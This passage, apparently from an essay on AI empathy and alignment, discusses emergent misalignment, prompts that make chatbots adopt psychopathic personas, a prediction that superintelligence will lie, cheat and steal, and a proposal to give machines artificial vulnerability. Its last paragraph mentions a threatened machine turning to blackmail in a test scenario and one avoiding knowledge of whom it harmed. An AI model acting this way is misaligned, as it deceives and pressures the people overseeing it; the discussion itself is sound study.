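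Trained kindness may also be fragile. Stewart argues that an AI system that acts lovingly as a strategy could stop as soon as its calculations changed. This assumes that the system has another goal that kindness serves, which may not be true of a model trained simply to be helpful. But emergent misalignment can make even such a model malicious. Crable describes research by the doctoral student Roshni Lulla, who found that a little prompting could make chatbots adopt psychopathic or narcissistic personas, while strongly prosocial prompts only made them neutral. Her results seem to conflict with the finding that models play villains worse than heroes, though a chatbot can easily become nasty without playing a villain well.

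Today's mostly friendly chatbots may be a poor guide to later systems. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes predicts that, unless someone invents new techniques, artificial superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it. He holds this view despite the evidence from language models, which would count against it only if superintelligence turned out to resemble them.

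Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science Robotics* that machines need affect as well as understanding, because teaching them to recognise emotions and act out empathy without affect promotes sociopathic behaviour. They propose making machines artificially vulnerable. Two of them, Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man, had outlined in 2019 how this might work. Certain internal variables would represent the machine's health, and the machine would act to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset that balance and good ones would restore it.

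Vulnerability alone would not be enough. Carl can be hurt, and he may be afraid of prison, but Mrs Hale's fear still doesn't trouble him. The proposal depends on the link between harm to other people and the machine's own state. Developers would have to build that link and make it work in situations they hadn't foreseen, which is the same difficulty they face in training a model to be helpful.

A machine with something to lose might also be more dangerous when threatened, as the effect of adding desperation in the blackmail scenario suggests. If harming people upset its balance, it could restore that balance by helping them or by avoiding information about whom it had harmed, much as a distressed person can help or leave the room. A good test of the proposal would compare such a machine with one trained only to be helpful, in unfamiliar situations where each could easily avoid learning what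 it had done.
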